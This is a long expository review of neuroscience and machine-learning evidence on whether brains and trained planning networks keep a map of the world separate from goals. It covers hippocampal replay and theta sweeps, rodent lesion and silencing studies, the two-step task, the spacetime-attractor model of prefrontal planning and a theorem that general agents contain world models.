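*Reservoir computing model of prefrontal cortex creates novel combinations* summarises the theory as predicting that sequences mostly run forwards before a run and backwards after it. Before the animal sets off, need is high for the places ahead of it. After an unexpected reward, gain is largest at the place just before the reward, then at the place before that, so the updates work backwards.

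Pfeiffer and Foster's forward paths to a newly learned home well are a good match for this theory. Carey and colleagues' result might fit too. After a thirsty day, a rat might have stored values of 10 for the water arm and 5 for the food arm. Now it is hungry, and the arms are really worth 3 and 9. Replaying the food arm would raise its value to 9, which is still below 10, so the rat would still choose water and the gain would be 0. Replaying the water arm would lower its value to 3, and the rat would then choose food, for a gain of 5 − 3 = 2. It should therefore replay the water arm, even though it no longer wants water. But if the food were worth 14, replaying the food arm would have a gain of 4 and should come first, so the theory allows a bias toward either the wanted or the unwanted arm.

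In both cases one update corrects the choice, and updating either arm again brings no further gain. But the bias in Carey and colleagues' rats lasted through the session. A rat with separate stored values for food and water, as in Millidge and colleagues' model, wouldn't have needed any updates.

Gillespie and colleagues' results are a bigger problem for the theory. Lowering the value of an old goal is useful only while the rat might still go there, and the rats stopped favouring it within a few trials. Replay of the old goal peaked several trials after the rewards stopped and stayed elevated for at least two more goals. But the experimenters chose each new goal from arms that had not yet been the goal that session, so an old one would hardly ever become useful again. Gillespie and colleagues therefore doubt that replay was updating the values that guided the rats' choices.

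The theory could still hold if stored values fade and need refreshing. The rat would then have a reason to replay places it hadn't visited lately, but updating values would partly be memory maintenance. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* (2026) proposes a model without values, in which rewarding or surprising events form stronger memories that later reactivate more easily. This would explain why rats keep replaying an old goal after it has become useless.

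To rank updates by gain, the brain would have to know what each update would change before making it. Mattar and Daw's theory therefore describes which memories would be best to replay, but not how a brain could find them with little computation. In *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, Diekmann and Cheng (2023) avoid this problem with a rule that chooses experiences to replay based on how strong they are, how similar they are to others and whether the brain has just replayed them.

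### Theta sweeps towards the goal

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that the planning may happen in theta sweeps, using memories that replay has maintained. Some of the early evidence came from *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals* (Wikenheiser and Redish, 2015), a study that recorded rats choosing between goals of different value. Sweeps reached further ahead when a rat had set off for a distant goal than for a near one, and their length predicted where it would stop. On arrival, the sweeps were similar wherever the rat had started, so the length of the whole journey doesn't explain the difference.

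On a track, however, the goal is usually straight ahead, so a sweep towards it might only be following the animal's movement or head direction. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, separated these directions with the Honeycomb maze, which has 61 hexagonal platforms that experimenters can raise and lower. A rat waits on one raised platform for about 10 seconds, often turning round. Two neighbouring platforms then rise, and the rat steps onto one of them. It reaches the unmarked goal through a series of these choices, and often has to move sideways or away from the goal along the way.

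Yu and colleagues decoded 137,651 sweeps from five rats, with about 105 place cells per rat. The sweeps pointed towards the goal more consistently than in the direction of movement, and hardly followed head direction. When a rat walked away from the goal, its sweeps ran backwards over places behind it. In the four rats that learned a new goal, the sweeps pointed more towards the new goal than the old one. One of the four needed six days of training to switch, and the fifth rat never did, so the task offers little evidence that rats can swap goals instantly.

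In the last five seconds of the wait, the sweeps also pointed more consistently at the goal before correct choices than before wrong ones, even after accounting for distance. The evidence for this difference comes from five rats and a one-sided test (*p* = 0.03). The rats didn't yet know which platforms would rise, so they could not have been using these sweeps to compare the available steps.

*Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* (2022) reports that rats' ripples quickly came to represent a learned goal without any goal-oriented theta sequences. But Yu and colleagues reanalysed Pfeiffer and Foster's recordings and found a bias towards the home well that was roughly twice as strong on trips home as during foraging.

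*New findings begin to resolve theta sweep debate* (Mesa, 2026) reports that two other teams found that sweeps alternate between left and right by default and turn towards a target when the animal has one. Edvard Moser's team recorded from the entorhinal cortex and a neighbouring region while rats chased food on a string. The sweeps narrowed towards the food even when it was out of reach. Moser is inclined to call this attention, and regards sweeps as at most a short-range planning mechanism. Antonio Fernandez-Ruiz's team had rats learn three water locations that changed between sessions. Sweeps towards those locations appeared among the usual left-right ones, and the hippocampus preferentially replayed them during ripples.

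A sweep can point at the goal without being a search for it. Yu and colleagues reproduced their findings with a simulated network that received the direction of the goal as an input from outside the hippocampus. They suggest that this input comes from the retrosplenial cortex, at the back of the brain, or the medial prefrontal cortex. If they are right, another process has already worked out where the goal lies, and the sweep passes through the places in that direction. The sweep is still a useful rule of thumb for any destination, like straight-line distance on a road trip. It is enough to pick the nearer platform in the Honeycomb maze, but it wouldn't find a way round a long wall.

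### How to tell a search from an update

The timing of a sequence doesn't show whether the animal is searching or updating. In Mattar and Daw's theory, an update just before a choice can change that choice, and they count this as planning. Unlike the result of a pure search, the result of an update stays in memory. A rat that has stored the result can choose correctly later without the sequences, while a rat that searches afresh at each decision needs them every time.

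An experimenter could use a maze with barriers and several familiar feeding sites, and signal a new goal when the rat is already at a junction. After the rat had paused and chosen correctly once, the experimenter would return it to the junction with the same goal and block both replay and theta sweeps. The rat should still take the right path if it had updated its stored values, but not if it depended on a fresh search. Switching the goal at the last moment would also help, because the rat would have no time to revise its values. The blocking would have to leave the rat's sense of its current position intact, or the rat might choose wrongly for that reason alone.

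The recordings so far offer hints that replay updates or maintains what an animal has learned, and hints that it helps the animal compare options just before a choice. In an experiment with a safe arm and one that gave shocks, *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* (2023) found that nearly all replay happened at the main reward site between trials and hardly any at the choice point. This fits updating or maintenance better than a last-moment search. However, one rat twice replayed the shock arm and then the safe arm just before entering an arm, as if comparing them. *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* (2025) looked at the striatum, where stored values might change. Its results are compatible with replay that strengthens learned values in some circuits and corrects them in others, but also with replay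 that favours likely or familiar paths.

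## What lesions and silencing show

Recordings can reveal a signal for a place or a goal, but the animal may not need that signal. To find out, researchers destroy or silence the region that carries it and see what the animal can no longer do. The damage, called a lesion, is permanent, but silencing wears off, usually within hours. They silence neurons with muscimol, a drug that stops neurons from firing, or by making the neurons produce a protein that lets light or another drug suppress them.

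### What a clean division predicts

Suppose the brain had one component for the map and another for the goal. An animal without the map should have as much trouble finding water as finding food, because it would use the same map for both. An animal without the goal signal should still know its surroundings but have nothing to aim for. Neither animal could plan a route to something it needs, so a planning test can't tell them apart. Two simpler tests could:

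| Test | Without the map | Without the goal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plan a new route to food when hungry | fails | fails |
| Pick the food it currently wants from two dishes in front of it | succeeds | fails |
| React when a familiar corridor leads somewhere new | fails | succeeds |

The last two rows form a *double dissociation*, in which damage to one region impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. One half of this pattern alone would be much weaker evidence. If an animal fails to pick the right dish but still notices the changed corridor, picking the dish may be the harder task, and damage almost anywhere might have had the same effect.

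Even the full pattern can mislead, because an animal that passes a test after losing a region may have learned to pass it using another region. For example, rats with hippocampal lesions tend to learn unusually quickly to cross a chamber when a tone warns of a shock, which could suggest that the hippocampus only hinders this learning. *Hippocampus and Two-Way Active Avoidance Conditioning* (Wang, Bast and colleagues, 2015) compared lesions with temporary silencing, and the silencing revealed a hippocampal contribution that permanent lesions can hide. Zheng's maze-solving mice, born without a hippocampus, are an extreme case because their brains had a lifetime to adapt.

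Silencing leaves less time than a lesion does for other regions to take over, but it can make a region look necessary for a task when it isn't. Suddenly silencing a region may disrupt the regions that normally receive its signals, even if they could do the task without it after some practice.

### Devaluation without the hippocampus

To pass a devaluation test, a rat has to know which lever produces which food and what that food is now worth. If the hippocampus held all knowledge of what leads to what, rats without it should fail. In *The role of the hippocampus in instrumental conditioning*, Corbit and Balleine (2000) destroyed the dorsal hippocampus, where most place-cell recordings come from, and trained rats to press two levers for two foods. After eating their fill of one food, these rats pressed less for it, as rats with intact brains did.

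The lesioned rats failed a different test, in which pressing one lever stopped making its food more likely. Normal rats then pressed that lever less, but the lesioned rats did not. Corbit and Balleine concluded that the dorsal hippocampus represents whether an action causes its outcome. If so, the lesion damaged the rats' map but left their goals intact.

Further experiments contradicted that conclusion. Corbit and Balleine had made the lesions with electric current, which also destroys nerve fibres passing through the damaged area. In 2002 they and Sean Ostlund traced the effect to the entorhinal cortex and its outgoing fibres, which run through the dorsal hippocampus. Later silencing experiments pointed to the ventral hippocampus, at the other end of the structure, and found no such role for the dorsal part.

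The dorsal hippocampus does matter for devaluation, but only briefly. In *Goal-directed actions transiently depend on dorsal hippocampus*, Bradfield, Leung and colleagues (2020) silenced it in rats that had worked for the two foods for only a day or two. These rats pressed both levers about equally, while the controls favoured the lever for the food they had not just eaten. Silencing made no difference if the rats had another four or five days of training, or if the researchers waited a week before the test.

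Normal rats showed the same pattern when tested in a different but familiar chamber. They failed the day after brief training, but passed after longer training or a week's delay. Bradfield and colleagues suggest that rats at first rely on the hippocampus to remember the training as an event in a particular place, and that other regions later store what the rats need to know.

One of their results is hard to reconcile with the idea that the memory starts in the hippocampus and then moves. In the experiment with the week's delay, half of the rats in the silenced group had the hippocampus silenced during training, and the group still passed. If the hippocampus had to record the memory first, those rats should have had no memory to transfer. Either the silencing was incomplete, or other regions recorded the link between lever and food from the start but could not use it the next day. Bradfield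 and colleagues also leave open whether the rats that failed had lost the memory or could not use it to make a decision.

### The two-step task

Pressing a lever takes little planning, so researchers often use the *two-step task* to study choices whose consequences depend on a second choice. *Hippocampal Contributions to Model-Based Planning and Spatial Memory* (Vikbladh, Meager and colleagues, 2019) tested patients on a version in which the player first picks one of two spaceships. Ship A flies to the purple planet 70% of the time and to the red planet 30% of the time, and ship B does the reverse. On each planet the player picks one of two aliens, which may give a reward. Each alien's chance of giving one changes slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

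The informative trials are those on which a ship makes its rarer trip. Suppose the best alien on the purple planet pays out 50% of the time, and the player believes the best one on the red planet pays out 40% of the time. Ship A is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.47 and ship B is worth 0.43, so the player takes ship A. It lands on red, the alien pays out, and the player raises the estimate for red to 60%. A model-free player, who repeats whatever was rewarded, takes ship A again. A model-based player works out that ship A is now worth 0.53 and ship B 0.57, and switches to ship B.

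In 2017 Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody used a version of this task for rats. *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* recounts their finding that silencing either the dorsal hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex made the rats' choices less model-based. This was causal evidence that the hippocampus contributes to planning. But the hippocampus is supposed to hold the map and the orbitofrontal cortex to represent outcomes, and silencing them had the same kind of effect. That result is consistent with two separate components, but also with a map and goals thoroughly mixed across both regions.

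Vikbladh and colleagues also doubt that heavily trained rats solve the task by planning. After enough practice, an animal could learn a rule such as "switch ships after a reward on the red planet if you took ship A", which leads to the same choices as planning. People need much less training, so the team tested 19 people with epilepsy whose surgeons had removed the front of one temporal lobe, including on average more than half of the hippocampus on that side.

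The 19 healthy controls mixed model-based and model-free choice fairly evenly. The patients leaned towards model-free choice, though the difference between the groups was modest (*p* = 0.043). Among the patients, those who had lost more of the right hippocampus planned less, even after allowing for total lesion size. The patients won about as many rewards as the controls, because the payouts in this task are so random that planning hardly helps.

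The same people also had to remember where objects lay in a virtual arena. The patients were worse at using the arena's boundary to locate objects, but no worse at using a nearby landmark. Controls who were better at using the boundary also planned more, and this relationship was weaker in the patients. Vikbladh and colleagues take this as a sign that planning and memory for places depend on the same part of the brain. They are cautious about which part, because the surgery also removed neighbouring tissue, including part of the amygdala, and years of epilepsy may have caused some of the difference.

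Even a perfect result in the two-step task would be weak evidence about whether the brain can swap goals. The player wants the same rewards throughout, and the ships' routes never change. A player using a successor representation would store 0.7 for the purple planet and 0.3 for the red one under ship A, and would switch ships at the same moment as a player using full planning. The task also doesn't always elicit planning. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* found no sign of model-based choice in the task, even among healthy participants.

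### Finding a remembered place

Animals can often navigate without a working hippocampus, even though navigation is the function traditionally associated with it. In *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023), Duszkiewicz, Rossato and colleagues in Morris's Edinburgh laboratory repeated the task in which Pfeiffer and Foster had found replay of upcoming paths to a home well. They infused enough muscimol to silence the dorsal and intermediate hippocampus for more than two hours. The 28 rats took somewhat longer paths home on the second to fourth trips of the day. After that they ran home as directly as they did without the drug, even though each trip started from a different place.

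The drug was working, because the same dose severely impaired 15 of these rats in a pool with a hidden platform that moved every day. Without the drug, they found the platform much faster on the second trial than on the first, but with it they were no faster even by the fourth. They also forgot where the platform had been the day before when they were on the drug.

So rats can reach a home well by a new path while the cells that would replay the path are silent. Replay may still have helped on the early trips. The well task may also be easier than the pool task to solve without a map. The rats stayed in the arena between trips, so they could have kept track of their own turns and distances, whereas in the pool the experimenter lifted them out and put them back somewhere else.

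The same laboratory later tested whether rats' need for the hippocampus depends on how they find their way. Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task*, hid food each day in a different one of six sand-filled wells. The rats found it in the morning's first trials and had to find it again 90 minutes later. One group started from different sides of the arena and had to use landmarks in the room. The other group started from the same box throughout a session and could remember the well's position relative to the box, such as far away and to the right. When curtains hid the landmarks, the first group's performance dropped to chance, while the second group did as well as before.

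Gobbo and colleagues then silenced dorsal CA1 with light while the rats waited in the start box. The landmark group chose wrong wells more often, but the other group was unaffected. Silencing CA1 for the whole trial was not significantly worse than silencing it only in the box, so most of the effect came from silencing before the rat set off. This fits their recordings from other rats. In the ten seconds before a landmark-using rat left the box, CA1 cells with fields at the well it would visit first were unusually active. This happened even on the first trial of the day, when the rat could not have known where the food was.

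This is some of the best evidence that hippocampal activity before a journey affects where the animal goes. It is less clear what the silenced rats were missing. They may have forgotten which well had the food, lost track of which box they were in, or known both but been unable to connect them. The other group's success narrows this down a little, because those rats also had a new goal every day and could remember it without dorsal CA1. The brain evidently has more than one way to store the day's goal, and only one of them needs the hippocampal map.

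The hippocampus may itself keep map and value separate. *Differential functions of the dorsal and intermediate regions of the hippocampus* describes rats moving through a virtual arena where one zone was worth more than another. When the experimenters silenced the dorsal part, the rats took less precise routes but still headed for the better zone. When they silenced the intermediate part, the rats wandered rather aimlessly. This is only half of a double dissociation, because silencing the intermediate part impaired the routes as well as the choice. The intermediate part also can't be necessary for every goal, since the muscimol in Duszkiewicz and colleagues' experiment reached it too, and those rats still ran home.

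### What the medial prefrontal cortex contributes

In 2003 Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau reported a double dissociation within the medial prefrontal cortex. They trained rats briefly on one lever and for much longer on another, then devalued the food. Normal rats pressed the briefly trained lever less but kept pressing the other out of habit. Rats with lesions of the prelimbic cortex kept pressing both. Rats with lesions of the infralimbic cortex, just below it, pressed both less, as if they had never formed the habit.

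The two areas therefore seem to support different ways of choosing. If one stored goals and the other stored the map, losing either would have impaired goal-directed pressing, which needs both. Goal-directed pressing also depends on many other regions. *Goal-Directed Action Is Initially Impaired in a hAPP-J20 Mouse Model*, which tested mice with a condition like Alzheimer's disease, lists parts of the striatum, amygdala, thalamus and orbitofrontal cortex as well as the prelimbic cortex. Unlike silencing dorsal CA1, damage to any of these regions impairs performance on the devaluation test even after many days of training. However, rats sometimes pass if the damage comes after training. That would be strange if the damaged region stored the current goal, but it makes sense if the region helps the rat learn which action produces which food.

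*The medial prefrontal cortex is required for prospective navigation* (Lee, Cho and Jo, 2026) came closer to separating knowledge from its use. Rats searched a pool for a hidden platform that moved 27 degrees round a circle after every trial, always in the same direction. Its first position each day was random, so a rat had to find it once and then predict the next three. Eleven rats had lesions centred on the prelimbic cortex, 11 had lesions in the neighbouring anterior cingulate cortex, and 13 had sham operations.

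From the second day, the rats with prelimbic lesions took longer than the sham group to find the platform. They visited its previous position as often as the others did, but then searched in a disorganised way. The rats with cingulate lesions performed normally. When the platform stayed in one place all day, all three groups found it equally well.

The rats with prelimbic lesions had kept their map of the pool and their memory of where the platform had been. They still had a goal, since they wanted to get out of the water and swam to a sensible place to look. But they could not work out a goal's next location from a rule. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the rats had failed to learn the rule or had learned it and could not apply it, because the lesions came before training. *Disentangling the Component Processes* reports similar problems in people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal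 cortex, who overlooked relevant information and searched fewer moves ahead in a game of four-in-a-row. Both results look like faults in the planner rather than the loss of a goal.

Animals can perform some other tasks well without the medial prefrontal cortex. Silencing it did not change how Duszkiewicz and colleagues' rats ran to the home well. Sajid, Zhou and Castro-Alamancos (2026), in *Medial prefrontal cortex encodes but is not required to generate goal-directed actions*, gave mice increasingly complex tasks in which they had to decide when to act and when to hold back to avoid harm. Neurons in the region responded to some features of the tasks, but the mice could learn and perform the avoidance without the region's activity. An experimenter with only the recordings might easily have concluded that the region was directing the mice.

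Silencing a brain region can even speed up learning. Emory News' *How mice learn to think out of the box* (2026) describes an experiment by Kai Lu, Robert Liu and colleagues in which female mice searched a T-shaped maze for a lost pup. By default, a mouse goes back to the arm where it last found a pup. A sound came from the correct arm, and 12 mice learned to follow it, half by the fourth day and all by the eighth. When the experimenters silenced the medial prefrontal cortex, most mice learned to follow the sound in two or three days. When they let the region work again, the mice went back to the old strategy.

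This result is compatible with that of Lee and colleagues, whose lesioned rats kept visiting the platform's last position. Those rats had no sound to follow, so they had no better strategy to switch to. Of the experiments discussed here, the Emory one also comes closest to removing a component and putting it back, because the mice gave up the old strategy sooner while the region was silenced and returned to it once the region was working again. However, the experimenters were switching a policy rather than a goal, since the mice wanted the pup throughout.

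### Whether any region holds a removable goal

The table compares how much rodents need each region for the main tasks. A dash means that none of these experiments tested the combination.

| Task | Dorsal hippocampus | Medial prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Run to a fixed home well from new places | slightly, on early trips | not needed |
| Find a hidden platform that moved today | needed | not needed after long familiarity with the pool |
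| Predict where the platform will move next | – | needed |
| Find today's food by landmarks | needed | – |
| Find today's food by direction from a fixed start | not needed | – |
| Press less for an unwanted food | needed only soon after training | prelimbic part needed, at least during learning |
| Avoid a threat | – | not needed |

Two rows show a double dissociation between the dorsal hippocampus and the prelimbic cortex. Rats need the dorsal hippocampus, but not the prelimbic cortex, to find a platform that was moved that day. After longer training, they need the prelimbic cortex, but not the dorsal hippocampus, to stop working for an unwanted food. The comparison combines experiments that used different methods, but the pattern is probably real.

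This is not a dissociation between map and goal, however, because each task requires both. To find the platform, a rat needs the layout of the pool and a memory of where the goal is, and the hippocampus may supply both. When the goal is a place, an animal that loses its map may have no way left to represent the goal. To work out which lever to stop pressing, a rat needs to know what the lever produces and what the food is worth, so a failure could come from either, or from the connection between them. *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires* describes a model in which lower parts of the frontal midline evaluate goals, higher parts select actions, and the two meet in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Damage there could leave an animal that knows what it wants and how to get it but doesn't act on that knowledge.

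Losing the map also doesn't impair every goal equally. Rats with a silenced hippocampus could still reach a home well and sometimes the day's food, depending on how they had learned to find it. The other prediction, that knowledge can survive without a goal to direct it, has partial support. Silencing the nucleus reuniens spared the map but hardly affected the rats' choices. Disturbing the orbitofrontal cortex misdirected rats, but nobody had checked whether their map was intact.

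A convincing case would need the missing tests from the first table, run in the same animals. With the supposed goal region silenced, a hungry rat should no longer pick the food it needs, even from a dish in front of it, but should still react when a corridor leads somewhere new. If the experimenters then made the rat thirsty and let the region recover, it should take an untried route to water it had passed while looking for food.

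## Networks trained to plan, compared with brains

Researchers can read every connection in an artificial network, record every unit and change any input, so they can look for a separate goal far more directly than in an animal. But if the network's map and goal turn out to be separate, the training its designers chose may have produced the separation, or the designers may have built it in by supplying the goal through its own input.

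### The spacetime attractor

In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues proposed that the prefrontal cortex is a *meta-learner*, a system that slowly acquires the ability to learn new tasks quickly. They used families of related tasks to train recurrent neural networks, whose units feed back on one another, and then froze the connections. The networks could still adapt to a new task from the same family, because their changing activity kept track of recent choices and rewards. On a version of the two-step task, such a network made choices much like a model-based player's, although its training algorithm was model-free.

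Training had evidently produced something that looked like planning, but the network's choices alone didn't show how it worked. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) designed part of the mechanism themselves by letting a network of this type pause and simulate sequences of actions before it moved.

*A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) proposes a planner, called a *spacetime attractor*, that doesn't imagine routes one at a time. An attractor network's activity settles into one of a limited set of stable patterns. In the fly's brain, for example, such a network settles on the direction the fly is facing. In the spacetime attractor, each stable pattern is an entire route. Each unit stands for being at one place after a certain number of steps, an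 idea that comes partly from El-Gaby and colleagues' recordings of prefrontal cells.

Once the network has settled, the activity *r* of the unit for place *i* in δ steps is proportional to:

exp(β*R*(δ, *i*)) × Σ *A*(*i*, *j*)*r*(δ − 1, *j*) × Σ *A*(*k*, *i*)*r*(δ + 1, *k*)

*R*(δ, *i*) is the reward available at place *i* in δ steps, and β sets how strongly reward counts. *A*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if the agent can go from *j* to *i* in one step, and 0 if it can't. The first factor draws activity towards rewards. The second favours places that the agent can reach from the previous step of the plan, and the third favours places from which it can reach the next step. The last step lacks the third factor because no step follows it. The network scales the activities for each step so that they add up to 1.

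Suppose a woman at home wants bread from a bakery that is open only one hour from now, and medicine from a pharmacy that is open only two hours from now. Home, bakery and pharmacy are an hour's walk from one another, and she keeps walking. The reward factor is 10 for "bakery in one hour" and "pharmacy in two hours", and 1 for everything else. If all the units for the second hour start out equally active, "bakery in one hour" gets about 91% of the activity for the first hour and "pharmacy in one hour" gets 9%. This raises "pharmacy in two hours" to about 89% of the activity for the second hour. She can walk to the pharmacy from the bakery but not from the pharmacy itself, so "bakery in one hour" then rises to about 99%. The network has found the right order without trying each route in turn. When she reaches the bakery, the pattern shifts by one step, and "pharmacy in two hours" becomes "pharmacy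 in one hour".

In this equation, *A* is the map and *R* is the goal. A new goal changes *R* but not the connections. When Jensen and colleagues set the reward input to zero after the network had settled on a route, the activity spread out again around the starting place, while the map remained in the connections. This separates the map from the goal causally, and more cleanly than any of the animal experiments did, but the designers built the separation into the network.

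### Goals that change during a trial

Jensen and colleagues compared their model with an agent that stores only values and one that uses an SR. All three navigated mazes on a 4 × 4 grid, with at most six moves per trial. In the hardest task, every square had a new random reward between −1 and +1 at every step, so the agent sometimes had to pass up a reward now to get a better one later.

| Task | Values only | SR | Spacetime attractor |
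|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is always in the same place | good | good | good |
| The goal moves between trials | poor | good | good |
| The goal moves during the trial | poor | poor | good |
| Every square has a new random reward at every step | poor | poor | good |

An SR can handle a goal that moves between trials because only the list of rewards changes. But its table adds up all future visits without recording when they happen. For the woman with two errands, it can only use the average reward at each place over the two hours, which is the same for the bakery and the pharmacy. If the table was learned from random walks, the expected visits are also the same whichever she goes to first, so the SR gives both orders the same value, even though one of them gets her neither bread nor medicine.

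One of the reviewers of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* pointed out that this advantage comes more from how the model represents the situation than from a new way of planning. An SR could treat "the bakery in one hour" and "the bakery in two hours" as different states. Jensen and colleagues accept this, and expect such an SR to work well for a single moving goal. They are less sure about the random rewards, because the SR would still average over random steps, as it did in the two-room problem. The SR would also need a table of 9,216 entries to cover the 96 states produced by 16 squares and 6 steps, whereas the attractor needs about 96 units and connections only between neighbouring steps.

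### What the trained networks learned

To find out whether training would produce such a planner, Jensen and colleagues trained RNNs with 800 units on the task with random rewards. Every unit could connect to every other. They used the best action in each situation as the training target, and penalised strong activity and large connections. The networks received their location and the reward each square would have at each step, but the reward input stopped before the first move, so they had to store the plan while carrying it out.

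This training did not require the networks to represent distant parts of the route, but a decoder could read the later steps from their activity before the first move. The code for "two steps from now" also stayed the same throughout the route. Jensen and colleagues used these codes to work out how strongly each network connected each square to each other square one step later. These connection strengths had a correlation of 0.91 with the layout of the network's own maze and 0.72 with the layouts of other mazes. The second figure is high because most pairs of squares in any maze on this grid are too far apart to connect, so the evidence that a network had learned its own maze is the gap between the two figures, which is fairly modest but consistent.

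In another version, the walls changed on every trial, and the network received their positions as input. It learned connections for every move that was possible in at least one maze, and the wall input suppressed the moves that were blocked. The map was partly in the connections and partly in the input, and the network could plan with both a new map and a new goal without changing any connections.

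Networks trained on simpler goals did not reliably learn an explicit code for the future. Their activity indicated whether they would visit a square at some point in the trial, but usually not when, which is closer to an SR. They used weaker activity and smaller connections than the networks trained on random rewards. They failed when tested on random rewards, whereas the networks trained on random rewards could also handle the simpler goals. All of these networks had a new goal on every trial, so training an agent to pursue many different goals doesn't guarantee that it will learn an explicit code for the future. A solution that needs less activity and smaller connections may be good enough.

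Jensen and colleagues also changed a trained network's plan by stimulating its code for a single square in a maze. The maze had one good route and one slightly worse one, and the square was on the worse route. Weak stimulation had little effect, but stronger stimulation switched the whole plan to that route, including steps they had not stimulated. This is close to the missing experiment in animals, in which someone would write a destination into the brain and the planner would work out the rest. When the stimulation stopped, the network returned to the better route, which suggests that a lasting change would have to reach whatever signals which squares are good.

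### Where the reward input comes from

The designers of these networks supplied that information. One reviewer objected that working out the rewards should be part of planning, and that the network might only be processing a sequence of actions already in its input.

The final version has a good answer to the second point. In the task with random rewards, the input at every step shows high and low rewards all over the maze, including many that the agent can't reach in time, but it doesn't include a route. The trained networks' choices also followed long-term value more closely than immediate reward, so the networks weren't just heading for the largest reward nearby.

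On the first point, Jensen and colleagues reply that they set out to explain planning for a known reward, and that rewards have no single source. A chess player knows what checkmate looks like. Someone with one egg left after breakfast may remember that tomorrow is a friend's birthday and realise that it is now worth going to the shop before it closes. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus and orbitofrontal cortex may help to select the goal, but they don't model this. That is a reasonable limit for a theory of planning, but it leaves out the part of the system that decides which task to take on next, which Rohin Shah asked about in the debate on retargeting.

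The other reviewer doubted that the result was specific, since RNNs might develop some code for future time in any multi-step task. The networks trained on simpler goals partly answer this, because they also had to plan several steps and mostly didn't develop the code. The same reviewer's complaint about short horizons is harder to answer, because the trained networks planned at most six moves, and a version that received reward information throughout planned only four or five ahead. *eLife*'s assessment of the final version nevertheless called the evidence for the mechanism "compelling".

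### A warning from grid cells

Networks can also resemble brains because of design choices that have little to do with the task. In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete examined the claim that networks trained to keep track of their own position develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs. Most learned to track their position, but only a small minority developed grid-like cells. Whether a network did depended on details of the output its designers trained it to produce, such as the shape and width of the artificial place cells. The width also set the spacing of the grid. Learning to track position was therefore not enough to explain the grid, though someone who had seen only the networks that developed one would have concluded that it was.

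Jensen and colleagues tested several designs. The codes also appeared when the network received rewards throughout the trial, and when it chose directions of movement instead of squares. But when they labelled rewards by clock time ("at step 4") instead of by time from now ("in two steps"), the networks learned more mixed codes that were harder to interpret. They trained the networks by showing them the best actions, and expect reinforcement learning to give similar results but have not tested it.

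The network resembles a theory of how the brain plans, as well as the brain itself. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *A new theory of planning* (2025) reports that the network solved its problems "in exactly the same way that they [the researchers] predicted the brain solves them". That prediction still needs testing in animals. One test would be to activate prefrontal neurons that represent a place three steps ahead and see whether the animal tends to be there three steps later.

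### What a general agent has to know

Jensen and colleagues studied one kind of network on one family of tasks. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals must contain a world model, however it was built or trained. They use "world model" to mean an estimate of the transition structure. Researchers use the term for things as different as video generators and learned simulators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.

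The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a bus is on time 30% of the time, and the agent will ride it ten times. Before the first ride, the agent presses a left button to bet that the bus will be on time at most *k* times, or a right button to bet that it will be on time more often than that. With *k* = 2, the left bet wins 38% of the time, so a competent agent presses the right button. With *k* = 3, the left bet wins 65% of the time, so the agent switches. An observer who sees only which button the agent presses for each *k* can infer that the bus is on time about three times in ten. By repeating this for every action in every state, the observer can reconstruct the whole map.

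If the true probability is *P*, the error in the estimate is at most:

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here *n* is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ is now its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For *P* = 0.5 and *n* = 51, a perfect agent's choices reveal the probability to within 0.1. The choices of an agent that succeeds only a quarter as often as the best possible agent reveal it to within 0.2, and reaching 0.1 would take goals of 201 steps. An agent that often fails must therefore still contain a lot of information about the world if its goals are long. The result doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only the immediate effect of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be perfect at its task without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

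They also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the assumptions of the proof, but the average error in the recovered map was still low. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random or can't see everything around them, and shows that it also holds for less general agents.

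The theorem is strong evidence that flexible agents know how their world works, but weaker evidence that they keep this knowledge apart from their goals. Its definition of an agent includes a goal input, so the theorem assumes that the goal can change. Richens and colleagues also say they prove a world model exists in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". The folder of written directions from the bakery example would pass their test, because anyone who read enough of the sheets could work out the street plan, even though the folder doesn't contain one.

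The number of possible goals is a better argument for a separate map. It grows extremely fast with the number of steps, so an agent couldn't store directions for every goal and would have to share knowledge between them. A map is an efficient way to do that, but so are cached routes and rules of thumb.

Giving an agent its goal as an input also isn't enough to make it generalize. Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, studied agents that learn by imitating recorded journeys and receive the destination as an input. Suppose some recordings go from home to the bakery through the market square, and others from the school to the pharmacy through the same square. An agent trained on these recordings often can't get from home to the pharmacy, even though it has seen every part of the route. Lawson and colleagues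 improved such agents by also training them to predict what they would encounter far ahead, which approximates an SR. This extra training encouraged the network to learn a map, which imitation with a goal input had not done sufficiently.

### Agents that accept a new reward without retraining

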